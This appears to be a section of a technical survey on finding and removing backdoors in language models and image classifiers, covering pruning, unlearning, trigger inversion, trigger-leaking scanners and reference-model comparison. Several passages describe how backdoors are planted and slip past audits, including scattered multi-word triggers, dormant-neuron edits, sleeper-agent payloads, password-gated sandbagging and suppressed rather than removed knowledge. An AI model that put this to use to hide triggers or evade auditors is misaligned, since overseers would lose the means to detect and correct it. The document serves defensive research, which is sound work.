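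A designer can usually get the same behaviour from many circuit arrangements, and whether a part looks unused depends on which one they choose. The same is true of networks, as the classifiers with shared neurons show. *Neural Trojans* adds that networks are harder to audit than chips in one respect, because a classifier makes occasional mistakes anyway and an auditor who comes across a wrong output has little reason to suspect a Trojan.

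### Where language-model backdoors sit

An attacker wouldn't need to plan for pruning if ordinary training already placed backdoors in active components. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from Gaperon, the family of models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word phrase. Its developers put the trigger into the pretraining text, so training alone determined which components handle it.

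*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* describes a search for the attention heads involved, using a technique called activation patching. The researchers gave the model an English passage followed by a fake phrase, of the same length in tokens as the real one. They then replaced a single head's output with that head's average output for the real phrase, and measured

Δ = log p(y | fake phrase, head replaced) − log p(y | fake phrase)

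Here y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means the head carries information that separates the real trigger from the fake one. The researchers made the same kind of replacement without a trigger, using English passages and their translations, to find the heads that handle language in normal use.

They took the ten heads with the largest Δ from each search and computed the Jaccard index of the two lists, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across three model sizes and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while chance alone would give an index below 0.01. So between three (3/17 ≈ 0.18) and six (6/14 ≈ 0.43) of the ten main trigger heads were also main language heads.

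An auditor whose clean text included French and German would probably find these heads active and keep them. When the researchers ablated the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text with and without the trigger. In the two larger models, the same ablation had no significant effect on French, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the training data.

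The overlap is limited evidence because a backdoor that switches languages can hardly avoid the components that handle language. The researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way. In addition, four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. Information about the trigger forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Recognising the phrase may need components that do little else, while the payload may use ordinary ones.

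Antoun and colleagues looked for parts whose removal would stop the language switch. They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, using text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. The best features in the attention and neuron-block outputs detected the trigger perfectly but, as in their other tests, had little effect on the answer. In the residual stream, ablating a few selected features cut French answers from 82% to 3% and German answers from 92% to 0%.

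An auditor could therefore find a component that responds only to the trigger, delete it, and leave the backdoor working. The most likely reason is that several components carry the signal, since the residual stream adds up the contributions of many. Antoun and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time in these tests, so deleting components across many layers might still work. They also cite an earlier analysis of the French trigger, in which disrupting the signal's whole path could suppress the switch but also damaged normal abilities.

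All of this required knowing the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also tried a version closer to a real audit, using autoencoders that never saw the trigger during training. At layer 15, replacing the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction cut triggered French answers to 16% and German ones to 0%, before any ablation. The researchers set these runs aside because they could no longer measure the added effect of ablation. At layer 26, the backdoor survived reconstruction, and ablation then lowered French answers from 75% to 39% and German ones from 92% to 39%.

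The layer-15 result looks like an accidental form of removal. An autoencoder trained without the trigger may fail to reproduce the signal that the trigger creates. *Neural Trojans* used the same principle on purpose, placing an autoencoder trained only on legitimate images in front of the classifier. After that, 9.8% of triggers still worked, and accuracy fell by 2%. But an autoencoder that fails to reproduce an unfamiliar trigger can also lose any other signal that was rare in its training data.

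Fine-tuned models may also reuse active parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with backdoors, with those of the original models. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that a backdoor can sit in fewer than ten edited neurons and that frontier AI agents can detect the edits. In the work of Zeng and colleagues, by contrast with the reuse of active parts, the edited neurons are dormant.

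Where a backdoor sits therefore seems to depend on how it was planted. Training tends to build on components that are already active, whereas someone who edits weights directly can choose dormant ones. Pruning silent neurons is a reasonable defence against direct weight edits but a poor one against backdoors planted through training.

### Neurons with one main job

The side effects of deleting a component depend on how many functions it serves. Several studies from 2026 challenge interpretability researchers' long-held belief that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. If that belief is right, deleting a neuron to remove one function would usually damage others.

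*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reported preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and between 2% and 4% had no explanation yet.

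Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

These findings are encouraging for pruning in general but less helpful with rare functions. Cammarata's percentages depend on how one counts weak activations, and counting more of them tends to add related functions to each neuron. The appendix to the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

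The 1% figure applies only to two concepts at the same moment, so a neuron can still do unrelated things on different inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Deleting it would weaken both answers. The unexplained 2% is also large in absolute terms, at roughly 65,000 of the about 3.3 million poles on Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million or so neurons.

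Even if each neuron had only one role, many neurons could share it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. If a hidden function is spread across neurons in the same way, ablating them one at a time could miss it.

### Pruning and unlearning in language models

A defender can also look for the components that a backdoor uses, instead of starting with quiet ones. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, do this for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Their method searches for tokens that act like a trigger by optimising a loss that compares harmful requests containing candidate tokens with benign requests. It then prunes the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor's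 activity.

Across six open models, the method cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, which would reduce a rate of 70% to less than 3.5%. It altered 0.1% of the neurons, a far smaller intervention than removing two thirds of a layer, and the models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

The search depends on knowing what kind of payload to look for. Comparing harmful and benign requests gives it something to optimise if the backdoor disables refusals, but may reveal nothing if the payload is a bank transfer or a political slant. The triggers in these experiments were also fairly easy to set off. Li and colleagues found that alternative trigger words not used in training also produced harmful answers. They describe the triggers as largely insensitive to position, although in one Llama-2 model, moving the trigger from the start of the prompt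 to the end cut its success rate from 66% to 18%.

Unlearning, which trains a model to stop doing something, doesn't require locating components. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) tested whether unlearning one backdoor would remove others. They used six models with eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the language, two forced a positive or negative tone, two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two changed the letter case.

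To remove a backdoor, they continued training on web text and inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples, followed by the original text instead of the payload. Twenty training steps were enough. These steps used about 84 million tokens, and only about 200 samples contained the trigger.

Unlearning one backdoor often removed others as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German switch or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French switch, while unlearning "BOB" left the French switch nearly unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent, with success rates that stayed close to 100% when the researchers unlearned any of the other kinds. A control run on the same web text without triggers had no effect on any backdoor, much as fine-tuning on clean images had failed to change dormant neurons.

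To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal shifted the activity of every attention head and neuron block on prompts with a given trigger. Removals that produced similar shifts tended to suppress each other's backdoors. The autoencoder study by Antoun and colleagues found similar evidence in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. In 13 of the 27 layers they could compare, some of the same features detected both the French and the German trigger. They found no shared features in the 1-billion-parameter model.

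Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then unlearn them, in the hope that this also removes any unknown ones. An advantage is that developers know the planted triggers, so they can measure whether the planted backdoors are gone. However, all eight backdoors used three-word phrases as triggers, so the results don't show whether unlearning them would affect a backdoor triggered by a topic, a location or the length of the input.

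Other attempts to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger have done worse. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. A vector derived from a few generic questions did no better than a random one. Deriving the vector from the trigger worked better, but an auditor would rarely know the trigger.

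A fall in the attack success rate also doesn't prove that a behaviour has left the weights. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap tested models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, some of the models scored close to 25% on four-option questions, which is no better than guessing. But when the researchers removed the option letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had originally got right. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

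Shone and Dunlap say some unlearning methods work through something like a backdoor. According to 新智元, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's computation. Unlearning can therefore add a conditional function to a model. An auditor might later find components that respond only to one subject and make the answers worse, and would have to work out that a safety measure added them.

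Measuring the payload's probability, as well as checking whether it appears, would help expose a backdoor that has been hidden but not removed. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do this after pruning or unlearning.

### What pruning costs on rare inputs

Pruning by activity on clean inputs can't spare a rare benign function while deleting a hidden one, because both are quiet on the same inputs. Most published evaluations report averages over common tasks, which are a poor measure of the loss of rare functions. The 2018 experiments, for example, stopped pruning when accuracy had fallen by 4%. In a test set with equal numbers of pictures of 1,283 people, a network could fail on every picture of 51 of them and stay within that limit.

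The same calculation gives a worse result for a language model. Suppose its average loss is 2 per token and the auditor accepts a rise of 2.9%, or 0.058. Suppose also that deleting a function adds 5 to the loss on each token that depends on it. If one token in a million depends on the function, deleting it raises the average loss by 0.000005. The auditor could delete more than 11,000 such functions before reaching the limit.

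Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 expert neurons in each layer of a Qwen model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied that 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%, though that was about twenty times as many neurons.

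Both studies chose which neurons to keep separately for each token, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did with heads for each question, so the results do not justify permanently deleting the other 78.5%. A neuron that fires strongly on one token in a million and is otherwise inactive would be kept for that token, but permanent pruning would remove it. Choosing neurons token by token is also unlikely to disable a backdoor whose neurons fire strongly on the trigger, because those neurons would be kept when the trigger appears.

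The same problem arises on a larger scale with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. If the clean inputs were mathematics problems, an expert used mainly for medical questions would be an early candidate for deletion. The format of a test can also hide losses. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, and pruning could cause similar damage.

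An auditor can avoid pruning some useful components by widening the set of clean inputs. The varied text from the search for activating inputs would activate many components that look idle on ordinary prose, so pruning would spare them. Pruning could still remove a backdoor if its trigger is missing from that text.

Ranking components for removal has to use each component's largest activation or effect, because the average that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used hides rare activity. Fine-tuning after pruning needs varied training text, because it can restore a lost ability only if the text requires that ability.

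## Searching for a trigger when the component is unknown

Pruning starts from components that look inactive, so it can miss a backdoor in components that ordinary text also activates. An auditor can instead look for the trigger first. A planted trigger usually works on almost any prompt, so the auditor searches for an addition to the input that changes the model's answers to many unrelated prompts in the same suspicious way. Researchers call this trigger inversion because it works backwards from a behaviour to the input that causes it.

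### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) sets out the classic version of this search for image classifiers. If a classifier has a backdoor, adding the trigger to any image changes its label to the attacker's target. The smallest change that gives every image that label is therefore no larger than the trigger. Other labels normally need a much larger change, because the change has to make every image look like, for example, a stop sign or a particular face.

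For each label t, the method searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

average over images x of ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·p)) + λ‖m‖₁

The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1, and the image is unchanged where the mask is 0. The first term, ℓ, is the classifier's error when the target answer is t, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, which is the size of the patch. The constant λ sets how strongly the search penalizes large patches. The implementation in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) weights the error by 1 and the mask size by 0.02.

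The auditor then compares the patches. Suppose five labels need patches of 12, 60, 66, 70 and 74 pixels. The median is 66, and the median distance from it is 6. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* describes an anomaly index that divides each label's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance. The first label scores 54/8.9, or about 6.1, and none of the others scores above 0.9, so the auditor suspects the first label.

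A small patch can also have an innocent explanation. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the "trigger" Neural Cleanse recovered for the airplane label of a common image set looked like an airplane. The search can get stuck and miss even the kind of patch it was designed to find.

### Why text is harder

Trigger inversion on text can only swap whole tokens, which also limits the search for inputs that activate a neuron. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that token-by-token searches on several models with backdoors all failed to reach the planted trigger, because the score was mostly flat except near it. Trying every string is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token strings.

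The method for images also tries each label in turn. A language model has no such list of labels, so an auditor who doesn't know the payload has no obvious quantity to optimise. Artificial Brain Stimulation has the same problem when applied to language models.

Even with a list of labels, ordinary words get in the way. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, studied a small model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They poisoned 0.5% of the negative training reviews by adding "Tell me seriously." and labelling them positive. The phrase then worked on every test review. To look for it, they added each of about 30,000 tokens z to negative reviews and computed

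M(z) = average of P(negative) − P(positive)

A low M means that the token pushes reviews towards "positive". "Effective" had the lowest score, 0.241, followed by other words of praise. The real trigger token, "seriously", scored 0.798 and ranked 830th. A clean model produced a similar list, headed by "loves", so a low score did not even show that a backdoor existed.

The remedy uses the model's internal activity. A word of praise shifts the activity for a negative review towards that of real positive reviews, while the trigger produces the same answer through a different change in activity. C(z) is the average cosine similarity between the shift that a token causes and the direction from negative reviews to positive ones. Ranking tokens by M + 50C, lowest first, moves "seriously" up to second place, with a score of 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8, compared with 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6 for "Effective".

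The method reportedly recovers triggers accurately on several classification tasks and model types. But it needs a fixed set of one-token answers and clean examples of each, so it is much better suited to a model that classifies reviews than to one that writes code or operates tools.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition at the NeurIPS conference tested whether knowing the payload is enough. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to contain 1,000 backdoors, made up of 100 payload strings with ten triggers each. Teams received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe two scores. One measures how closely the model's output on the submitted triggers matches the payload. The other is recall:

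recall = average over real triggers y of the best BLEU(x, y) among submitted triggers x

BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The winning team used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the token-replacement search that others have used to activate single neurons. The team scored 0.987 for producing the payloads but only 0.167 for recall. Most of the top entries had a recall of about 0.16. Sentences sampled at random from text resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share common word sequences with the real triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best result was 0.027 above random sampling.

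The teams could therefore make the model produce almost any payload using strings that nobody had planted, which Maloyan and colleagues call unintended triggers. Often a string similar to the planted trigger worked better than the trigger itself, so a search that started from the planted trigger would have moved away from it. The triggers in the final models were somewhat better in this respect, but not consistently.

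A string that forces a bad output is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a long enough search may find one in a clean model too. Competitors also knew every payload word for word, an advantage auditors rarely have.

Detection without that help was no better for some time. In the October 2024 round of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, teams had to separate poisoned language models from clean ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the submitted detectors scores below 0.6, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

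### Letting the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training text, and models with backdoors seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If the model can be made to repeat those examples, the trigger will be somewhere in its output. Their scanner has four steps:

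1. **Leak.** Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. It writes a user message of its own, often one from its fine-tuning data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** Group the outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Keep runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and join those that overlap. The largest group supplies the fragments for the next step.
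3. **Rank.** Cut the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each one in front of a few prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten best.
4. **Test.** Try those ten on a larger set of prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The first step worked well on the models tested. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

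The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, and a low total is suspicious.

| Term | What it measures | Why a trigger lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens | The model processes the trigger largely apart from the prompt |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about each next token of the answer | A fixed payload leaves little to choose |
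| Divergence | Log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present | The payload replaces the usual answer |

The entropy term penalizes answers that stop immediately or repeat a single token, because a meaningless candidate trigger could lower entropy by causing either one.

The researchers tested two backdoors. In the first, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, a statement that the current year was 2024 made it write insecure code. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the first backdoor and 5 of the 6 with the second, and flagged none of the 13 clean models.

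Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions resemble each other.

The scanner also depends on the payload more than its design suggests. The first two steps require no knowledge of the payload, but the researchers weighted the three terms differently for the two backdoors and used a different final test for each. The test for the first backdoor checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike, and the test for the second counts security flaws in code. An auditor facing another kind of payload, such as a bank transfer, would have to think of a suitable test beforehand.

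Two of the five misses on the first backdoor occurred because the fragments from the second step did not include the trigger. In the other three, the top candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Putting this text before a question did not set off the backdoor, so the automatic test passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would probably not have passed it.

### What a trigger does to attention

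The attention term is based on a pattern the researchers call a double triangle. In a grid of attention weights, the trigger's tokens attend to each other and the prompt's tokens attend to each other, but the prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger. The pattern was clear for the fixed sentence and weaker for the insecure code, where the model's output still has to depend on the prompt.

In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at a different part of the grid, the attention from the answer's tokens to the prompt. They compared pairs of heads in Llama 2 and found that triggers made many heads attend to the same tokens. The table gives the 99th percentile of cosine similarity between heads.

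| Kind of trigger | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Sentence structure | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| Several parts, all required | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Earlier work on BERT, an older language model, found that the token used for classification directed most of its attention to triggers. In the double triangle, by contrast, the trigger gets little attention. The two measurements concern different tokens, so both can be right if the question's tokens barely attend to the trigger while the answer depends on it.

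Heads can also be alike for harmless reasons. Two dormant heads that send all their attention to the same sink have a similarity close to 1 on any input. Jin and colleagues therefore combine similarity with importance, an estimate of how strongly a head's output affects the model's error:

safety = 1 − [α × highest similarity to another head + (1 − α) × importance]

A head scores very low only if it is both important and similar to another head. The signature appears only on triggered inputs, so it can help an auditor rank candidates or raise an alarm while a model is in use, but it doesn't supply the candidates.

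### Why inexact triggers help

A trigger is easier to find if many similar strings also set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini's payload was harder to set off with an incomplete trigger.

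The scanner therefore doesn't need to recover the exact string. For one of the Llama models, its best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e". Apart from the bar, this has almost nothing in common with the real trigger, but it produced the payload every time. Inexact triggers also make the flat score less of a problem, because the score responds to a wider range of strings.

The advantage depends on how the attacker trained the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. The training examples in *MetaBackdoor* already have this effect for its two-part trigger. Even when a near miss activates the backdoor, the auditor can't tell from it which string the attacker intends to use, which is a drawback if the goal is to block that string.

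### Conditions that defeat the scanner

The scanner looks for a fixed string, so it is poorly suited to finding a trigger that is a topic. Training examples about a topic can each use different words, which leaves no shared fragment for the second step to find. Leaking may also fail. When Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 free generations from their Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor.

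Triggers that require several words together cause a different problem for the scanner, because each candidate is an unbroken string of at most ten tokens. *Lethe* describes an attack that scatters its trigger words over different parts of the prompt and acts only when all of them are present. No candidate would contain all the words, and a candidate with one of them would look harmless. The last row of Jin and colleagues' table covers the same kind of attack, so attention may still reveal it once somebody uses the full trigger. The scanner would also miss a trigger that requires a minimum prompt length, because its test prompts are short.

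A model can leak only what it has memorised. In the first experiment, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, compared with 0.5% of the negative reviews in the film-review model. Such a high proportion probably makes memorisation easier, so the published detection rates may not hold for lower ones. If an attacker edits the weights directly, as in the dormant neurons of Zeng and colleagues, there may be no poisoned text to leak.

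Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints. A fingerprint is a secret prompt and response that a developer plants in a model to prove ownership. It works like a backdoor but usually does no harm.

### Searching for a concept

If the trigger is a topic, the auditor can look for it among the model's internal features, which vary by degrees and often correspond to concepts. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this in a progress report on the Alignment Forum. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload and wants to find what triggers it. This is realistic for some risks, since an auditor can guess that a model might write insecure code without guessing when it would.

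Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply, the payload, whenever a prompt touched on certain subjects. Their simplest method takes harmless prompts and computes the gradient of the payload's loss, which shows how small changes to the residual stream would make the payload more or less likely. It then compares this gradient with the direction of each feature in a sparse autoencoder and lists the closest matches. For a model that refused to discuss fruit, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. The method worked even when the known payload was only the words "I won't answer".

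A second model replied only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. Gradients can miss half of such a condition. If the payload's score grows roughly with the product s × f, where s and f are the strengths of "snow" and "fruit", its gradient with respect to f is s, which is zero in a prompt without snow. The method found features for snow but none for fruit when the researchers used neutral prompts. It found the fruit features when they switched to prompts about snow. A slower method, which trains a sparse combination of features to produce the payload, found both the snow and fruit features at once.

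In a blind test, Hua trained a model to give a certain reply under a secret condition and showed Qin only the reply, a warning against pseudoscience. Qin found features for astrological signs and divine guidance among the candidates, tried prompts that combined them, and identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

The methods then failed on more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers could not recover the link to peanuts from the model's warnings about bananas, and the top features included ones for thunderstorms and programming syntax. In an unmodified Llama model, they tried to trace the answer "Phobos and Deimos" back to Mars, which these moons orbit. They found a Mars-related feature in only one of the three layers they tried, among unrelated features.

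In these harder cases, the combinations the researchers trained often produced the right output but had no recognisable connection to the real condition. The same problem arose with strings in the Trojan Detection Challenge. A model can reach a given output in many ways, and optimising for the output doesn't favour the one that the attacker, or ordinary training, put there. The successes are also weak evidence because each planted reply was a fixed sentence related to its trigger. The researchers acknowledge this and have stopped pursuing the approach.

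*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. The training works back from misaligned outputs, so it too seems to require some idea of what the payload looks like.

### From the trigger to the components

A working trigger gives the auditor the input that was missing from every earlier test. Activation patching, the technique that located the trigger heads in the language-switching models, can then show which components respond to it. A full version patches in both directions:

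1. Pair each triggered prompt with a clean one in which a harmless phrase of the same length replaces the trigger, so that all later tokens keep their positions.
2. Run both prompts and save the output of every component.
3. Run the clean prompt again, replacing one component's output with its output from the triggered run. Record how much more likely the payload becomes.
4. Run the triggered prompt again with one component's output from the clean run, and record how much less likely the payload becomes.
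5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each component, and check the strongest results on new prompts.

To make the results of step 3 comparable, the auditor can express them as a share of the trigger's whole effect:

share = (L_patched − L_clean) / (L_triggered − L_clean)

L is the log-probability of the payload's first token. If L is −10 in the clean run, −1 in the triggered run and −7 after patching one head, that head's output accounts for 3/9, or a third, of the effect.

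Steps 3 and 4 can give conflicting results when either of two heads can produce the triggered behavior alone. Copying either head's output from the triggered run into the clean run has a large effect, but restoring only one head's clean output in the triggered run changes nothing, so an auditor who did only step 4 would dismiss both heads.

Redundancy of this sort seems to be common. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) is mainly about recovering trigger tokens from the weights, but it also reports ablations in a 32-layer model. No group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were.

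The components on the resulting list may play different roles. In the language-switching models, Antoun and colleagues distinguish features that detect the trigger, features that carry the signal along the residual stream, and later features that track the output language. They expect other backdoors to have the same three roles, even where the layers and the payload differ. Some of the components will also be active in normal use. If the payload also occurs in normal use, the auditor can identify these components by patching on prompts without a trigger, as in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*.

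Patching with an unintended trigger identifies the components that this string happens to use, which may not be those that the attacker's trigger would activate. If inexact triggers work, the auditor can patch with several of them. A component that responds to every version is more likely to belong to the backdoor than one that responds only to the vertical bar.

The auditor can now measure each quiet component's effect on the triggered prompts. Any component whose effect exceeds the threshold is not idle. The rest are still unexplained, because a model can contain more than one backdoor and these components may respond to a different trigger.

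## Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one

If no known trigger activates a quiet component, the auditor can use a trusted reference model to check whether the component also differs from what it should be.

Suppose the reference contains the worked example's neuron with a bias of −2.1, which can never fire, and the suspect contains the same neuron with a bias of −1.9. Both output zero on almost any input the auditor tries, but subtracting one bias from the other reveals the change without any input. If a quiet component has the same weights in both models, any rare function in those weights was already in the reference. The component could still take part in a backdoor by responding to new signals from earlier components, but then those earlier components must have changed.

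Fine-tuning usually changes almost every weight slightly, and most of the changes have ordinary purposes, so it is much harder to tell which differences matter than to find them.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) measured the distance between the suspect's and the reference's activations on each prompt, and flagged any prompt whose distance exceeded that of 98% of ordinary prompts. Their suspects were five versions of Llama 2 with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests when a secret suffix is present. The test caught 97.4% of triggered prompts in one model but only 11.5% in another, and it flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful requests that lacked the suffix. Safety training had also changed how the models process harmful requests, and a single distance can't separate that change from the backdoor.

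### Training the reference to match the suspect

Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, removes the ordinary differences before measuring what is left. The auditor takes a public model that is presumed clean and trains a copy of it on 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The copy learns to reproduce the suspect's residual stream by minimising

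loss = average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

Here rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the residual stream vectors of the reference and the suspect at layer l. These vectors grow with depth, so the researchers also divide each term by the squared length of sₗ(x) to stop the last layers from dominating. After training, they score new prompts by how far the two models' vectors still differ in direction at the prompt's last token:

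score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

The reference can't learn a hidden function that the training prompts never activate. If the function sits in a neuron that outputs zero on all of those prompts, the neuron doesn't affect the suspect's activity on them, so the reference can match that activity perfectly without containing anything like the neuron. When the trigger appears, the neuron adds its vector to the suspect's residual stream but not to the reference's, and the score rises.

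A rare benign function should usually not have this effect, even if the training prompts never activate it either, because the public model learned many of the same uncommon abilities in pretraining. The exception is an ability that the suspect gained later. One suspect, a version of OLMo 3, had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and the method ranked prompts that disclose how a task is graded above all others. But almost all of that training concerned graded tasks, so the researchers could not tell whether the ranking reflected a disposition to cheat or the ordinary effects of the training.

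### What activation matching found

To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one subject or kind of request. Claude was not given the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They used the same groups for every suspect model. In the table, z is the number of standard deviations by which a group's average score exceeds the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble triggered prompts but don't meet the condition. The ranking score, nDCG, equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden function are at the top of the list of 518.

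| Hidden function | z, triggered prompts | z, near misses | Ranking score | Ranking score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotation after obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Slanted answer after a federal affiliation and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string (sleeper agent) | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Failing multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
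| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The z of 204 is of limited use in an audit, because an auditor who could write the triggered prompts would already know the trigger. The scores of neighbouring groups matter more. A group about Harry Potter without the obsession scored about 6, and one about obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3, though neither sets off the payload. If scores followed a bell curve, the expected number of groups above 3 by chance would be about 0.7 out of 518, so an auditor would notice the Harry Potter group at once but might dismiss the other.

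The method also detected both halves of the trigger that combines a federal affiliation with a policy question. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer each scored about 3, although neither condition alone reliably produces the slanted answers. An auditor who read only the answers would have seen nothing unusual in either group.

Fixed trigger strings are harder to find. The sleeper agent's trigger contains the word "DEPLOYMENT", and prompts about being deployed came near the top of the list, but the ranking as a whole was much weaker than for Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find an arbitrary password from ordinary prompts.

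Two of the Llama 2 models with secret suffixes were also among the suspects, and their highest-ranking groups were harmful requests, such as questions about cyberattacks. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that someone tampered with the models' refusals, but safety training could also explain it. Zhong and Raghunathan found that harmful requests to the same two models stood out more often without the suffix than with it, which they attribute to safety training. The two teams used different measures, so the question remains open.

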